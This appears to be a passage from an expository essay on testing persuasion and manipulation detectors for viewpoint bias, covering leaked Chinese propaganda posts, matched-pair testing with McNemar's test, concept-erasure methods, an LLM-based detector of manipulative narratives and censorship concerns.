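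The Chinese government's social media posts are a different kind of hard case because they mostly avoid taking positions on controversial issues. In 2014 a blogger published leaked emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district in Jiangxi province. King, Pan and Roberts extracted 43,757 posts from the emails for *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (2017). Government employees had written almost all of these posts while posing as ordinary citizens giving their own opinions.

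The researchers read a random sample of 200 posts and found none that argued with the government's critics or taunted foreign countries. They estimated that about 80% of all the leaked posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans, expressions of gratitude and tributes to martyrs, and that another 14% were praise or suggestions without any argument. They also estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year nationwide.

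"How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument" concludes that the government's posts aim to distract people, because they came in bursts, often around events that might bring crowds onto the streets. On the evening of the 2013 riots in Shanshan, Zhanggong district reported that it had created hundreds of posts, on subjects including local economic development and President Xi's "China Dream".

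King and colleagues also examined 128 posts by people whom other Chinese internet users had accused of working for the government. Of these posts, 65% were arguments or taunts, and only 5% were cheerleading. A classifier trained on such accusations would detect almost the opposite of what the government workers wrote.

A technique classifier would do somewhat better, since patriotic slogans count as flag-waving. But it would also flag a sincere tribute to a dead soldier, because the words could be identical. The researchers found they could pick out the fake accounts without reading the posts. To separate accounts that existed almost entirely for government posts from employees' ordinary accounts, it was enough to check that an account had commented on or forwarded something from the district government's page and had ten or fewer followers. These rules don't depend on what anyone wrote,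 though an investigator still has to decide whose page to start from.

### Testing with matched pairs

For texts that do have a persuasive form, the most direct test of separability uses matched pairs, which are alike in topic and rhetoric but opposite in viewpoint. Two gardening blogs that mention the incinerator in passing, one in favour and one against, would make a pair. Suppose a tester collects 500 pairs in which neither page is persuasive, and a detector produces these invented results:

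| | Flags side B's page | Passes side B's page | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags side A's page | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Passes side A's page | 70 | 370 | 440 |
| Total | 90 | 410 | 500 |

The false-positive rate is 12% for side A (60 of 500) and 18% for side B (90 of 500). To find out whether chance could explain the gap, the tester can ignore the 390 pairs in which the detector treated both pages alike. If the detector favoured neither side, the other 110 pairs should split about evenly. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

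(40 − 70)² / (40 + 70) = 8.2

If there were no real difference between the sides, this number would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, and 8.2 about 0.4% of the time. The detector is therefore almost certainly harsher on side B. The gap of 6 percentage points has a 95% interval of about 2 to 10 points. Both pages in a pair cover the same topic in the same manner, so the gap can't be explained by side B writing about angrier subjects.

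If the 110 pairs had split 55 and 55, both false-positive rates would be 15% and McNemar's statistic would be zero, but changing the viewpoint would still have changed the detector's decision in 22% of pairs. For example, the detector might wrongly flag side A more often on immigration and side B more often on climate change. Such a detector passes the statistical test over the whole set but fails the causal test.

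Some of those changes would happen anyway, because any rewording can push a borderline page across the threshold. The tester should also reword some pages without changing their viewpoint. If this rewording changes the decision on 20% of pages, viewpoint explains very little of the 22%.

A detector that never flags anything would score perfectly on both tests. Phan and colleagues found the same problem with chatbots, and they score helpfulness separately because a chatbot that hedges every answer treats both sides alike but is useless to both. The equivalent for a detector is to run a second set of pairs in which both pages are persuasive and report recall for each side.

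### Why good pairs are hard to write

Changing only the viewpoint of a text is nearly impossible. An opponent of the incinerator might ask, "Do we want our children breathing Hale's next mistake?" and a supporter might answer, "Do we want our children drinking from wells the landfill has poisoned?" Both lines appeal to fear and mention children. But if the landfill has contaminated two wells, the second line describes something that has already happened, while the first is a guess about the future. Readers could reasonably find the first more manipulative, and a detector that scored it higher for that reason wouldn't be biased.

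Using a language model to rewrite pages saves work but introduces other changes, such as smoother grammar or a calmer tone. *RATE* (2024) corrects for these changes in reward models, which score chatbots' answers during training, by rewriting each text twice. Suppose a page supporting side A has a persuasion score of 0.30. A language model rewrites it to support side B, and the score rises to 0.42, so changing the viewpoint appears to add 0.12. The model then rewrites that version to support side A again, and it scores 0.40. Both rewrites carry the model's style, so the fairer comparison is between 0.42 and 0.40, and viewpoint accounts for only about 0.02. This correction assumes that both rewrites have similar side effects, so it would fail if the model's writing were more careful for one side than for the other.

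The paired prompts by Phan and colleagues are a useful model for such a test, although they were designed for chatbots' answers rather than detectors. Phan and colleagues paired 50 left-coded topics with right-coded counterparts, such as gun control with Second Amendment rights. They put both topics into the same requests, for example to argue that each one is good or bad, which gave 1,000 pairs of prompts. They then used another language model to assess whether the two answers used equally favourable or hostile rhetoric. They don't count a strong stance as bias if the chatbot's answers are equally tough on both sides. Similarly, a detector can be strict as long as it applies the same standard to everyone.

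A tester could run a detector on pairs of the chatbots' answers, but people would first have to check that both answers in each pair are equally persuasive, because many are not. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 for attacks on two religions, it wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined a blanket attack on Islam and offered to criticise particular practices instead. The best commercial model scored 47.4% for consistent rhetoric, and a small model that the researchers trained for the purpose reached 61.5%.

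Some of the paired topics aren't comparable either. Socialism and capitalism make a natural pair, but the list also pairs "Systemic Racism" with "Rugged Individualism". Hardly anyone defends systemic racism, so a chatbot that argues for it less warmly than for individualism isn't showing much political bias. The topics also come from American and Western politics, as Phan and colleagues note, so a tester in Poland or India would need a new list.

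### Removing viewpoint from a model's representation

A builder can also try to remove viewpoint from a detector, not just test for it. A language model represents a page as a list of numbers called an embedding. If pages from the two sides have different average embeddings, a classifier can use the difference to tell them apart. *LEACE* (2023) presents a standard method for making the two averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible. After this adjustment, a linear classifier, which uses a weighted sum of the numbers, can't predict the side of the pages used for the adjustment any better than if it gave every page the same score.

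A more complex classifier may still recover the viewpoint. Adversarial training, which Baly and colleagues used to hide outlets from their model, has a similar weakness. According to *LEACE*, earlier researchers showed that a newly trained classifier can often recover what such training was supposed to remove.

Removal can work well when the unwanted information has little to do with the task. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) removed the source from embeddings of American political texts, so that tweets and bills about immigration grouped together by subject. Viewpoint is a harder case because it may correlate with persuasion. Suppose a collection contains far more persuasive pages from side B, and a perfect detector scores persuasive pages 1 and ordinary pages 0. The table shows the simplest way to make the two sides' average scores equal, which is to lower all of side B's scores by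 the same amount:

| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pages that are persuasive | 10% | 90% |
| Average score before removal | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Persuasive page after removal | 1 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary page after removal | 0 | −0.8 |
| Average score after removal | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector now catches every persuasive page from side A and none from side B. The average score no longer differs between the sides, but a persuasive page's score depends almost entirely on its side. By the statistical test, removing viewpoint has made the detector worse.

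This holds beyond the example. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the shares differ, a linear score that is still useful for the task can't have equal averages for the two groups both overall and within each class. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) similarly shows that, for any features, linear or not, removing group information both overall and within each class removes everything useful for prediction. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) shows that if group information is removed overall, the error rate on at least one side must be at least half the difference between the shares. That minimum is 40% in the table but only 5% if the shares are 10% and 20%, so the error may be acceptable when the shares are close.

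A removal method that preserves more task information doesn't necessarily help. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) designed one that keeps the linear relationship between the embeddings and the task. But they proved that a linear classifier trained from scratch on the adjusted embeddings, without the usual penalty on large weights, makes the same predictions as one trained after LEACE. Their method is more useful when nobody can retrain the classifier.

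He and colleagues modified the method to equalise the two groups' averages only among examples with the same task label. For persuasion, that would mean making side A's persuasive pages resemble side B's, and doing the same for ordinary pages. They tested it on photographs of faces and on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung without revealing whether the patient had a chest tube. Among images with a tube, 88% showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. The unmodified method made the detector less accurate and still left the tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The new version recovered most of the lost accuracy but left the tube about as detectable.

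The new version might suit persuasion detectors, but it needs training pages labeled for both viewpoint and persuasion. It also relies on those labels being correct, so if annotators wrongly marked side B's calm pages as persuasive, it would preserve the mistake.

Newer methods also remove information that only complex classifiers can use. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai and Ravfogel (2026) report a better balance than earlier methods between removing information and keeping the embedding useful. Their method can also switch an attribute in an embedding from one value to another. If this worked for viewpoint, a tester could switch a page's embedding from side A to side B and see whether the persuasion score changed, without writing a matching page. Someone would still have to check that the switch hadn't changed anything else.

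### Who separates manipulation from criticism

Removal methods depend on already having good labels for persuasion. In *LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives*, Schneider, Steuber and Dreo Rodosek (2026) tried to separate manipulation from legitimate criticism with a prompt. They collected 1.26 million posts from X, Reddit and Telegram, mostly in German, and looked for the storylines of foreign influence campaigns. The prompt described documented campaigns, such as Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that cloned the websites of real newspapers. It also gave examples of legitimate criticism. The model was supposed to let through ordinary criticism of the government, scepticism about policies and complaints about personal finances.

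"Human experts" defined the narratives and supplied the examples, and Google's Gemini turned these into a structured prompt. The experts and Gemini then refined the prompt over several rounds. The paper doesn't give the experts' names, number or politics. Their material on the campaigns came from public institutions, security agencies, fact-checkers, research organisations and news outlets. These are sensible sources on foreign interference, but Western governments run some of them, so the list of campaigns partly reflects what those governments chose to investigate.

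To validate the prompt, one person judged 100 posts that the model had flagged and 100 that it had passed, without seeing its decisions. This person could set aside very ambiguous posts as "borderline", and the researchers replaced those with others. Precision was 0.66 and recall was 0.92. Both figures would probably be lower in real use, because the replaced posts were the ones that test whether the model can distinguish manipulation from criticism. With only one rater, the researchers also couldn't measure whether someone with different politics would have made the same distinction.

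The recall figure is also probably too high, because half the posts in the sample were flagged, while the paper suggests that the filter flags only about a tenth of all posts. The figure implies that the rater found about 6 manipulative posts among the 100 that the model had not flagged. If so, across all posts the filter correctly flagged about 83,000 and missed about 68,000, for a recall of around 55%. Six posts are too few for a precise estimate, and the true recall could be from about 35% to 80%.

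One false positive was a post whose author would vote for a party only if its programme included "#Remigration", a slogan for sending migrants back. The model flagged it as an appeal to a threatened identity, but the rater thought it could be one citizen's private opinion. The prompt defined manipulation as intentional and coordinated, but the model classified one post at a time, and a single post can't show coordination. The model could only detect a resemblance to a known campaign, which many sincere posts also have.

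Schneider and colleagues acknowledge this "blurry line". They expect to remove the false positives in their next step, which groups similar posts into clusters and discards isolated ones. That should remove random mistakes, but it won't remove a slogan that thousands of citizens sincerely repeat, because their posts are similar enough to form a cluster.

The program found 41 clusters, and the researchers describe four main themes: a plot to replace the native population, a proxy war against Russia, a climate dictatorship and the right-wing party AfD as Germany's saviour. Left-wing sources were prominent in the Reddit posts, but none of these themes is left-wing. This may be because foreign campaigns concentrated on right-wing themes in that election, or because the prompt only picks up the kinds of manipulation that its examples describe. A tester could use a matched pair to help distinguish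 these explanations, replacing "#Remigration" in the post with the name of a wealth tax and checking whether the model still flagged it.

### The worry about censorship

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, warn that methods for making AI systems safe can also serve censors. They argue that the methods work for any goal, so whoever defines the unwanted content decides what the system suppresses. One such method is filtering training data. They write that keyword lists and blocked domains can remove particular facts or events, and that trained classifiers can remove more abstract viewpoints. A model can't produce information that it never saw, unless someone adds it back. They cite a Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies already use keyword lists to filter out material that conflicts with "core socialist values".

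They don't discuss persuasion detectors specifically, but the warning applies to them. If somebody replaced the Russian campaigns in Schneider and colleagues' prompt with an opposition movement's slogans, the same model would collect dissidents' posts. A government could likewise use a topic rule like TildeOpen's to remove discussion of its own crimes.

Ball and Hackemann also discuss counterarguments to their warning. One is that governments that want to censor AI have other methods, such as banning foreign models, as China does. Another is that constitutions and independent courts protect free speech in liberal democracies, and European law restricts manipulative uses of AI. They don't want alignment research to stop, because models without safeguards can help criminals and harm vulnerable users. They call for tests for suppressed information, competition between providers, and more openness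 about how companies build models.

The reply about bans is weak because everyone can see a ban, but a user can't tell which pages are missing from a model's training data. The legal reply depends on the country. Ball and Hackemann note that it requires states willing and able to enforce the law, and that in the United States the First Amendment may even protect companies that slant their own models.

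Another possible reply is that a detector that responded only to persuasive form would be a poor tool for censorship. A censor wants to remove calm, well-sourced criticism at least as much as angry criticism, but this detector would let the calm criticism through and delete many of the government's own slogans. A stance detector would suit the censor better. The greater risk is that builders believe their detector finds manipulation when it partly finds viewpoint, because they could then remove one side's arguments without meaning to. Outsiders could discover this with matched pairs, but only if the builders let them run the detector.
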